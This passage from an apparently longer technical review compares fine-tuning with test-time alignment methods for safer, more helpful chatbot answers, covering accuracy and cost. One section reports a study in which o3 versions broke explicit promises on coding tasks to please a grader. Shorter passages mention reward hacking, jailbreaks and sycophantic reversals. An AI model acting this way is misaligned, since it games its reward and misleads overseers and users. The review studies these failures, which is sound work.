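Prompts, examples and revision act on a model only through text, so they work even on closed models. For a model that already follows instructions, they can match or beat further preference training. They are much less effective at turning a pre-trained model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that can hold a conversation.

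### Three examples instead of training

A pre-trained model may respond to a question by repeating it or inventing more questions. In-context alignment puts a few example exchanges before the question, so that a helpful answer becomes the natural continuation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, URIAL. Its 1,011-token prompt contains general instructions and three questions with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it fits and a short summary.

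The idea came from measuring what fine-tuning changes. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the pre-trained version ranked each token the chat model chose. The chosen token was the pre-trained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. The rest were mostly words like "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone or begin a refusal. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that alignment mainly teaches it a style.

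These figures understate the change, because at every step the pre-trained model saw what the chat model had written so far. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 8% is about 16 tokens, and a single one can change what the user gets. In the headache example, only an answer that begins with "Have" includes a question about warning signs.

URIAL nevertheless did well in its first tests. GPT models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after its official fine-tuning. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after RLHF, but the 7B version did slightly worse with URIAL (4.33) than after RLHF (4.47). The 7B version's safety score was 1.57 with no examples in the prompt, 4.29 with three and 4.97 with eight.

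### The gap that remained

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer gets a score out of 10.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: fine-tuned | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: fine-tuned |
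|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on first answers for only two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, and it lost on second answers every time. Some of its apparent success came from the decoding settings, which always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 for URIAL. Adding more examples helped at first, but the benefit levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

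Zhao and colleagues then used the same examples both as a prompt and as training data for SFT. For the first answer in a conversation, the two methods were about equal on Mistral with up to 50 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. For the second answer, fine-tuning was clearly better, and prompting did worse than using no examples. All the examples were single exchanges, so only the fine-tuned models had generalised to longer conversations. Prompting with two-turn examples raised Llama's score for second answers from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the fine-tuned model's score.

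More recent work measures how much information it takes to adapt a model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that brings a model to a given score, where the program could contain a prompt, training data or adapter weights. The pre-trained Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% on grade-school mathematics with a program of about half a kilobyte, and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. Prompts such as URIAL gave modest gains at the shortest lengths, and training did better when the program could be longer. The smaller Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score before the developers fine-tuned it, but afterwards programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference. Part of this difference may arise because the fine-tuning data included training problems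 for the same benchmark.

Automatic search can also find better prompts than people write. *GEPA* (2025) has a model describe what went wrong in its failed attempts and then revise the prompt. Across six tasks, this beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial answers. This is the best evidence here that a prompt can replace reinforcement learning, but success at these tasks is easier to measure than whether a patient got a safe and useful answer.

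### Putting the reward into words

A fixed prompt gives every user the same guidance. Test-time preference optimisation (TPO), which Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, proposed, writes new guidance for each question:

1. The model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model compares the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and explains why one is better.
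3. It turns the explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The process repeats from step 2 with the best and worst answers so far, and finally returns the highest-scoring one.

The standard setting is two rounds, or 15 answers in total. Suppose the first five answers to the headache question are four of A and one of B. B lists warning signs, so the model writes an instruction to check for them, and suppose this raises the chance of answer C from 5% to 30%. Fifteen answers sampled without the instruction would include C 54% of the time, compared with 98% for five sampled without it and ten with it.

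Revision can therefore get past the coverage limit of best-of-N, because the instructions change the distribution the model samples from. With GPT-4 as judge, TPO with 15 answers beat best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and best-of-60 in 57.5%. The same mechanism could make reward hacking worse. If the overconfident answer D gets the top score, the model has to explain why D is good, and every later draft may copy D's confidence. Best-of-N can make D at most N times as likely, a limit that doesn't apply to TPO.

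Li and colleagues compared TPO with fine-tuning, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been through SFT. They trained a DPO version of this model with the same reward model that guided TPO, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is Meta's own fine-tuned version of the base model.

| Benchmark | SFT model | SFT model with TPO | DPO | Meta's Instruct |
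|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 16.8 | 40.5 | 23.1 | 34.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 27.8 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 36.9 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 44.1 | 69.7 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| XSTest (refusing only when necessary) | 87.8 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 88.7 |
| MATH-500 | 61.8 | 71.2 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

TPO beat DPO on every row, but its 17-point lead on AlpacaEval falls to less than one point after adjusting for length, so the judge was probably rewarding longer answers. The gain in mathematics is more convincing because those answers are either right or wrong. But TPO had 15 attempts at each question, while the DPO model had one. Li and colleagues did not test a DPO model with best-of-15, which would have been a fairer comparison.

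### Merging answers and planning ahead

TPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so it might miss something useful in a third. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TSAN, a method meant to combine the strengths of several answers. The model analyses the four best candidates in writing, then uses the analysis to merge them into a new answer. It criticises the merged answer, writes four revisions, and repeats the process for three or five rounds. TSAN is named after the attention mechanism inside language models, but its "attention scores" are paragraphs of text.

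With five rounds, the SFT model with TSAN beat Meta's Instruct model on four of seven measures, including safety and mathematics, and lost on the other three. It beat TPO on five of the seven. Instruct may have been an unusually weak baseline, because these models ran at reduced numerical precision and it scored only 24.0% on MATH-500, compared with 66.4% in the TPO study. TSAN's results were stronger on gpt-oss 20B, a newer open model, where it beat TPO on all seven measures and raised the Arena-Hard score from 72.5 to 82.8, compared with 75.2 for TPO.

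TSAN also raised the Arena-Hard score of Qwen-3-Plus, a closed model, from 47.3 to 72.1. On AlpacaEval, the model's raw win rate rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, but its length-adjusted win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. As with TPO, part of the apparent improvement seems to come from longer responses.

*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TMPC, a method that keeps good parts of answers instead of whole ones. It adapts a method from engineering in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. In TMPC, the model writes several full answers, and a reward model scores their segments. A small store keeps segments that score above a threshold as subgoals, and better ones replace worse ones. The model then writes new full answers that build on the stored segments.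 A segment can be a translated sentence, a group of sentences in a long reply, or a fix that makes a program pass one more test. For long replies, the standard setting uses one initial answer and three rounds of three new answers, for a total of ten.

Wang and colleagues tested TMPC on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows quality scores for translating Chinese literature.

| Into | Unmodified | SFT | DPO | TPO | Best-of-60 | TMPC |
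|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| Russian | 86.3 | 89.1 | 82.2 | 92.6 | 84.9 | 91.5 |
| German | 89.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 91.7 |

TMPC beat both kinds of fine-tuning in two languages and lost to both in German. The scoring metric differed from the one behind the reward model, so this result is better evidence than a score from the reward model itself would be. Reward-guided decoding did very badly on the same task. Translating into English, ARGS scored 64.0 and GenARM 61.2, both far below the unmodified model. For long replies, GPT-4 preferred TMPC to DPO and to best-of-20. TMPC also solved 61% of a set of programming problems, compared with 48% for TPO. However, the same tests guided its revisions and graded the results, and a medical chatbot would have no such tests to guide it.

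### Training a separate corrector

In TPO and its successors, the answering model has to find its own faults. Aligner, from Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, gives that job to a separate model. Ji and colleagues collected about 50,000 sets of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer, with corrections by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators. They first trained the corrector to copy answers, then to turn originals into corrections. If μ is the corrector, the probability of a final answer y′ is

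π′(y′|x) = Σ_y μ(y′|y, x) · π_ref(y|x)

where the sum runs over all the answers y that the frozen model might give. If the corrector turned answers A and B into C 60% of the time and left C alone, C's share in the headache example would rise from 5% to 62%. It would still reach 60% if the frozen model never gave C, because the corrector can write things that the frozen model would not.

Aligner falls between the two approaches because it fine-tunes a separate model to correct the answers of a frozen one. As with any fine-tuned model, the corrector's mistakes are in its weights, but one corrector can serve many models. Ji and colleagues applied theirs to 11, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On safety-related questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved helpfulness by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average. The 68.9% helpfulness figure in the abstract comes from separate tests of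 empathy and reasoning. Llama 2 70B Chat, which already had extensive safety training, improved in harmlessness by only 2–4%, and its helpfulness fell by 6.6% on one of the two question sets.

For the small Alpaca-7B model, correction gave more helpful answers than direct fine-tuning with SFT, RLHF or DPO. It was also safer than RLHF, and safer than DPO with three of the four training datasets. With the fourth, Ji and colleagues' own set of corrections, it was about as safe as DPO and SFT. Correction beat two self-criticism methods that need no training in six of eight comparisons. The exceptions were GPT-4, whose answers were more helpful with self-criticism, and Llama 2 13B Chat, whose answers were safer when revised according to written principles.

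Later versions move the correction to other points in the process. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects each sentence before the model writes the next, while *P-Aligner* (2025) rewrites the user's prompt. Med-Aligner corrects medical answers, and ClinAlign uses guided revision without a separate corrector.

### What revision requires of the model

A model must be able to interpret criticism to benefit from it. When Li and colleagues ran TPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model's reward score fell with each round. Less demanding methods can still improve small models. TSAN raised the same model's score, and TMPC improved its translations. Mo and colleagues suggest that comparing concrete answers is easier for a small model than interpreting abstract criticism.

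*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) separates finding a fault from fixing it. A large and a small model tried to improve flawed answers, with and without a user's feedback on what was wrong. On real conversations, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. The small model's larger gain shows that much of its difficulty lay in finding the fault, but it still failed almost half the time when told what was wrong. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that models resist outside corrections. Changes to sampling helped only modestly, and the paper recommends fine-tuning as the most promising next step.

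Most of these experiments also start from fine-tuned models. The 70B model that Li and colleagues call "unaligned" had already been through SFT, and Wang and colleagues used an Instruct model throughout. Their results suggest that revision can replace some preference training, but give no evidence that it can replace SFT. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) directly compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, using the same kind of 32-example prompt to detect illicit advertising. The tuned version did better in all three families, so fine-tuning had made the models better at using a prompt.

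Instructions can also become less effective later in a conversation. In their sycophancy experiment, Genadi and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models to be truthful. This did not reduce how often Gemma 3 4B abandoned a correct answer after the user expressed doubt, and it only partly helped Llama 3.2 3B. A method that revises every answer could in principle catch such a reversal, but only if its reward model or corrector detects that the new answer is worse. Ji and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

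## Which approach gives safer and more helpful answers in general use?

In direct comparisons, fine-tuning has usually produced the safest answers. Picking the best of about 20 answers can come close if the base model is already fairly safe, but otherwise falls far behind. Most token-level methods make answers safer but considerably less helpful. Some test-time methods have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on how accurately a model scores harm.

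### Putting a price on harm

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, and a single reward hides the conflict. Safe-RLHF, a version of RLHF from 2023, therefore trains two models, a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. It then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost within a budget τ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the same idea to frozen models. Their method, LARA, starts from the Safe-RLHF problem, which is to maximise

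E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ

The standard way to handle such a limit is to charge a price λ for each unit of cost, which turns the objective into

E[r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λτ

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward, and its optimum is the usual tilted distribution for that reward. As λ rises, the average cost under this distribution changes at a rate of −Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance of the cost. The average cost therefore never increases with λ, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the budget. The search uses a batch of scored answers from the base model and requires no training. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamples, which took about two minutes, and chose a value near the top of the resulting range to be cautious.

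In the four-answer headache example at β = 0.5, the overconfident answer D has a reward of 3 and makes up 7% of the tilted distribution. Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 1 to D and 0 to the other answers, and the budget allows an average cost of at most 0.01. Setting λ to about 1 lowers D's net score to 2 and its share to 1%, which meets the budget.

With best-of-N, the operator returns the answer with the highest r − λc, where a lower c means less harm. The table shows how the weight λ changed with the budget for best-of-20 on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

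| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Out of reach |

The calibration worked, as the average harm score stayed just within every budget that the model could meet. The last two rows show the coverage limit applied to safety. Near −4.5, the frozen model is running out of safer answers, and a larger penalty on harm can't push the score much lower. The budget also covers only the average over all prompts, so a chatbot could meet it with thousands of harmless answers and a few very harmful ones.

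### Best-of-N against Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with two fine-tuning methods, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that builds the safety limit into the preference data. All methods started from the same Llama 3.2 3B model after SFT, and the team repeated the comparison with Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails and tested the Llama models on 1,024 other prompts from that dataset. Two separate models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, scored the answers, and GPT-4o-mini rated both qualities from 1 to 10.

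Safe-RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, both on the two scoring models and with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On the scoring models, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. With λ = 0, best-of-20 gave very harmful answers, and with λ = 2 it was less helpful and only slightly safer. The three token-level methods, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, were all more harmless than the unaligned base model but less helpful. CD-Q did much better with GPT-4o-mini as judge, while ARGS and PARGS remained unhelpful. The team ran all three at a single guidance strength, so a lower strength might have reduced helpfulness less. They also had to write their own versions of SafeDPO and CD-Q, which have no public code.

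GPT-4o-mini gave best-of-20 about the same ratings at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Across all methods and settings, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two scoring models. Both ratings apparently reflected a single judgement of overall quality, so when a higher λ replaces an answer with a safer but less helpful one, the gain and the loss largely cancel out.

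Chittepu and colleagues therefore prefer the separate scoring models, which is reasonable for checking that λ works as intended. But those models come from the group that built BeaverTails, the dataset used to train LARA's reward and cost models, and they may share that dataset's weaknesses. If an unrelated judge detects no difference, patients might not notice one either. In medicine, helpfulness and safety also overlap, because an answer that leaves out the warning signs is both less helpful and less safe.

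The Apple study ranked best-of-N above every trained model, but it allowed up to 10,000 samples instead of 20 and graded answers with the same reward model used to select them.

### Unfamiliar requests

Best-of-N did much worse in an earlier comparison of alignment methods. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on ordinary instructions. They trained it on a mixture of instruction and safety preferences with PPO, DPO and two relatives of DPO: KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They also ran best-of-16 on the SFT model, using the reward model from the PPO run. Llama 3.1 70B judged the answers, and its safety verdicts matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time.

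The first three columns of results show the share of harmful requests that each system answered harmfully. Of these three request sets, only PKU-SafeRLHF resembles the training data. The last column shows the share of answers to ordinary instructions that were at least as factual as a reference answer.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Factual quality, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
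| SFT model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 60.5% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 62.6% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 62.1% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 66.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 58.9% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 66.2% |

Best-of-16 more than halved the rate of harmful answers to familiar requests. On DataAdvisor, it still gave harmful answers to 74% of requests, compared with 2% for PPO, even though both used the same reward model.

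Coverage explains only part of this. The SFT model answered DataAdvisor requests safely about 9% of the time. If every request had the same 9% chance of a safe answer on each draw, 16 draws would include one 77% of the time, but best-of-16 returned one only 26% of the time. Either the SFT model almost never refused most of these requests, or the reward model often scored another answer above a refusal. Neither problem would have stopped PPO, which trained on familiar requests that the SFT model already answered safely about 80% of the time. The tendency to refuse probably carried over to the new requests. Best-of-16 also needs varied answers to choose from. When Janiak and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature so that the 16 answers were nearly alike, the share of harmful answers on DataAdvisor rose to 88%.

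The trained models did not achieve this by refusing everything. They turned down at most about 5% of harmless requests. But they differed in other ways that matter to users:

- DPO's answers were long. On AlpacaEval, 26% were at least as concise as the reference, compared with 56% for PPO and 34% for best-of-16.
- When DPO refused a harmful request, it was the most likely to add useful guidance. On DataAdvisor it scored 75% for this, PPO 33% and best-of-16 only 4%.
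- DPO and KTO made a model's answers to the same prompt more alike in meaning on all four instruction sets. PPO did so on two.

The gap between best-of-16 and training is probably larger here than it would be for a current chatbot. LLaMA-7B is an old model, and its SFT stage included no safety examples, which Janiak and colleagues concede is unusual. Selection works best when the model already has a low average cost before selection and the test requests come from the dataset used to train the cost model, as was the case for the Llama model in the LARA study.

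### What a safety guarantee covers

A limit on average harm can hide a disaster. If 99 answers have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 500, the average is 5, well within a budget of 10. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set out to keep every single answer within the budget. Their method, InferenceGuard, tracks how much budget z remains as the model writes. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

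z_{t+1} = z_t − (safety cost of token t), starting from z₀ = d

where d is the budget. If z reaches zero, the objective assigns the answer an infinite penalty. A policy with any chance of overspending would then have an infinite expected penalty, so an optimal policy whose expected penalty is finite overspends with probability zero. This is the mathematical meaning of "almost surely".

The theorem assumes that safety costs are never negative, that the cost function can score unfinished answers, and that at least one policy always stays within budget. It applies to the optimal policy, which no one can compute, so the working system approximates that policy by generating several blocks of text at a time and keeping the best ones. A small trained network uses the model's internal state to predict whether the budget will last. The system uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one.

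In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the safety limit on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which did. Both were the highest rates among the test-time methods in the study. About 9% of Alpaca-7B's answers still exceeded the limit, which the ideal policy would never do. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues left jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) to future work.

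Value-filtered decoding instead guarantees a limit on how often it interferes with answers that were already safe. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) define V as the probability that an unfinished answer will end up safe if the base model continues it. The decoder bans every next token that would leave V below a threshold c, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose c is 0.5 and the candidates for the next token are "Most", "While" and "Have", which would give V values of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The decoder bans "Most", so the probability of "While" rises from 0.25 to 0.71 and that of "Have" rises from 0.10 to 0.29.

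If V is exact and at least one token always passes, the filtered model is at least as safe on average as the base model. The share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is also limited. When every prompt has the same probability p of a safe answer, that share is at most

c/(1−c) · (1−p)/p

For p = 0.9, at most 11% of safe answers trip the filter at c = 0.5, and at most 44% at c = 0.8. The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1−V)/V, as the answer grows. Among answers that end up safe, these odds behave like a fair bet, so their average stays at the starting value of 1/9. To trip the filter at c = 0.5, the odds must rise ninefold, to 1. Because they can never be negative, the chance of this is at most one in nine.

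In practice, a small classifier estimates V, so the proof no longer holds. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on needless interventions by setting the threshold on a separate set of safe answers. No similar correction restores the guarantee of greater safety, so they rely on experiments to support that claim. At the settings below, the filter outperformed controlled decoding with the same classifier on all three datasets.

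| Share of harmless answers | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Controlled decoding | 90.5% | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Value-filtered decoding | 93.5% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Needless interventions allowed | 45% | 85% | 65% |

The last row shows that these gains came at settings that allowed the filter to disturb between 45% and 85% of the answers that were already safe, although a disturbed answer can still be good. The filter tolerated errors well, and still beat controlled decoding in most settings after random noise was added to the estimates of V.

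In both guarantees, "safe" has a narrow meaning. InferenceGuard's safety rates came from the same cost model that set its budget. Einbinder and colleagues used one Llama 3.1 8B judge both to label the classifier's training data and to grade the results. A cost model trained mainly on requests about crime, violence or abuse could easily give the overconfident headache answer D a cost of 0. D would then fit within any budget, and a decoder that maximises reward would favour it. The guarantee would hold with probability one even though the patient would get false reassurance. Safe-RLHF would fail in the same way, so the remedy is to test any medical cost model on missed emergencies before relying on a theorem that depends on it.

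### Borrowing refusals from another model

When fine-tuning for a specialist subject erodes a model's safety training, a test-time method can put some of it back. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *ALIGNBEAM*, combine the specialist with a small, safety-trained "anchor" model for the first few tokens of each answer. The probability of each candidate token becomes

α · (anchor's probability) + (1−α) · (specialist's probability)

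before rescaling. Suppose the specialist starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "I", as in "I can't help", 5% of the time. If the anchor gives them 5% and 90%, mixing at α = 0.5 gives 42.5% and 47.5%, and the refusal takes the lead.

Earlier mixing methods needed two models that divide text into the same tokens. ALIGNBEAM removes this requirement by turning the anchor's 50 most probable tokens into text and looking up the same text in the specialist's vocabulary. It drops the roughly 12% that have no single-token match. The system starts three answers by mixing the two models, for six tokens by default, and the specialist finishes each one alone. A small judge model then picks the safest.

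The results below are for MedLlama-3-8B, a medical model, with a general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the anchor.

| Harmful requests refused | Specialist alone | With ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 40.2% | 91.7% |
| HarmBench, standard | 16.8% | 78.4% |
| HarmBench, with misleading context | 9.7% | 69.4% |
| WildJailbreak (elaborate attacks) | 14.1% | 16.2% |

These figures count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of about 20 phrases, including the word "sorry". That would be a poor measure in ordinary medical dialogue, where answers often begin with "I'm sorry to hear that". On these harmful requests, though, ratings by separate judge models also showed large gains. On AdvBench, the share of answers rated harmless rose from 59% to 99%.

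ALIGNBEAM barely helped against WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts can draw out harmful content after the mixed opening. Chawla and colleagues did not test attacks that unfold over several turns. The anchor also increased refusals of harmless requests that sound sensitive. With a general Llama model in place of the medical one, these refusals doubled from 11% to 22% on OR-Bench-Hard. A much simpler baseline, which starts every answer with a fixed opening, did about as well. It refused 98% of AdvBench's harmful requests and 24% of the harmless ones, compared with 94% and 22% for ALIGNBEAM. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling how the answer begins, and less from the mixing itself.

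### What training leaves in the weights

A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its developers want, and its behaviour won't reveal the difference as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models on cases where the two conflict. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

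| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke it when they had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The invented preferences changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The team found a similar trend, of varying strength, across 14 coding tests with trivial preferences such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set users against company leaders, with no grader involved, the balance changed much less over training. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its grader, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

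Best-of-N cannot teach a model this habit, because it changes no weights, but this advantage is limited. It still selects the answers that the grader scores highest, whatever the base model has learned. Most base models worth selecting from have also been through reinforcement learning, so they may already have the habit. Højmark and colleagues studied training for capabilities and tested models on coding tasks, so it is not yet known how far RLHF on ordinary conversations has the same effect. The effect may be smaller where safety training follows.

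The opposite argument is that safety training comes with every copy of the weights, while a test-time safeguard works only where an operator runs it. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the safeguard out, and a company can forget to connect it to one of its own products. This is a strong reason to train safety into models whose weights are openly released. It matters less when a hospital runs the chatbot itself, or when the provider of a closed model screens every answer.

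Later changes to a model can also weaken its safety training. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples substantially reduced refusals, and even a steering vector built for another purpose can reduce them. A safeguard outside the model can keep working after such changes. ALIGNBEAM's anchor, for example, keeps its own safety training however often someone retrains the specialist. InferenceGuard's predictor and the value filter's classifier are less protected because they read the base model's internal activations, which further fine-tuning alters. An operator who updates the model would need to check both safeguards again and probably retrain them.

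## What does each approach cost, and when are they combined?

Fine-tuning is usually cheaper for a busy chatbot because developers pay most of the cost once, while test-time alignment adds a cost to every answer. Newer test-time methods have reduced this difference, and developers can also combine the two approaches.

### What the money pays for

The one-off costs of fine-tuning are paying people to write and rank answers, building a reward model, training the language model (often several times, because good settings are hard to guess) and running a new round of safety tests. After that, each answer costs the same to generate as it did before fine-tuning.

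Best-of-N avoids the training run but still needs a reward model. PPO and GRPO need one too, so the reward model is an added expense only in comparison with DPO, which doesn't use a separate one. The finished system also needs safety tests. Once it is in use, the operator pays to generate and score extra samples for every answer, and for the memory that holds the reward model.

Extra computation does not always add much delay. Best-of-16 can generate its samples in parallel, so the user may wait little longer than for one answer, though the operator pays for all 16. Revision methods such as TPO must work in sequence because each new draft depends on criticism of earlier ones.

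The overhead of a guide model depends on its size relative to the main model. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which uses two small models to make a large one forget chosen material, estimates the added computation as 2n/M, where each small model has n parameters and the large one has M. Two 7-billion-parameter models therefore add 20% to a 70-billion-parameter one. The measured overhead stayed close to this estimate across more than 1,200 combinations of models. Emulated fine-tuning also uses two small models alongside a large one, while a single guide of the same size, as in GenARM, would add half as much.

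### A break-even example

Suppose a training run takes 500 GPU-hours (1.8 million GPU-seconds), generating one answer takes 2 GPU-seconds, and scoring it with a reward model takes 0.1. Best-of-16 then uses 33.6 GPU-seconds per answer, 31.6 more than a trained model. Training therefore uses less total compute if the chatbot will give more than about 57,000 answers (1.8 million divided by 31.6).

| N | Extra GPU-seconds per answer | Answers after which training is cheaper |
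|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 818,000 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 281,000 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 57,000 |
| 64 | 132.4 | 13,600 |

A hospital chatbot that gives 200 answers a day would take more than nine months to reach the break-even point of 57,000 answers. If the hospital retrained it every six months, it would give only about 36,500 answers between runs, so best-of-16 would stay cheaper. A national service with 50,000 answers a day would break even on its second day. If the developers needed three training runs to find good settings, the break-even point would rise to 171,000 answers. With one training run, and a guide model that added only 10% to the cost of each answer in place of best-of-16, it would be about 9 million, before counting the cost of training the guide.

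*HyperAlign* (2026) does a similar calculation for image generators, using measured times. It trains a small network in 8 GPU-hours to replace a search that other methods repeat for every image. For 1,000 prompts, training and generation together took 8.83 hours, compared with 66 and 83 hours for two test-time methods. At those rates, HyperAlign takes less total time after about 120 images. However, the test-time methods were unusually slow, taking four minutes or more per image.

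These calculations compare only costs and assume that both approaches give equally good results, which is doubtful when the base model rarely gives good answers.

### Steering only where the model is unsure

Token-level steering takes a lot of computation because a value model has to score every candidate at every step. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the base model, this adds about ten passes per token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by steering only where the base model's entropy exceeds a threshold, much as GGRO does with its nudging tokens.

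Hu and colleagues also train their value model differently. Earlier value models were trained to predict the final reward from every prefix of an answer, which pushed the scores towards a single value for the whole answer and gave the decoder little basis for choosing between tokens. Hu and colleagues require only that the scores average to the final reward, so individual tokens can score higher or lower.

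Steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most tests. Hu and colleagues report a roughly fourfold reduction in computation, comparing steering's two extra passes per token with eight for best-of-8. Including the base model's own pass brings steering to three passes per token, which lowers the reduction to about 2.7-fold.

Combining sparse steering with best-of-N needed a third to a sixth as many forward passes as best-of-N alone at matched quality. On one H200 chip, sampling time fell from 59 to 11 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and from 85 to 9 seconds with Qwen3-4B. The combination used about twice the memory because the value model has to be loaded alongside the base model. These timings are for one request at a time, so a server that handles many users at once might save less time.

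Sparse steering often gave better answers than steering every token, and the best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Whether it could replace fine-tuning depended on the base model. On ordinary instructions, GPT-4o rated the steered Qwen3-4B base model 7.69 out of 10, compared with 7.62 for the developer's fine-tuned version. For Llama-3.2-3B, the steered base model scored 6.25 and the fine-tuned version 7.37. The gap was wider on harmful requests, where the steered model scored 5.33 and the fine-tuned version 9.04.

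The best entropy threshold was typically around 1.0, so the method shares GGRO's weakness of missing confident mistakes.

### Rejecting segments instead of whole answers

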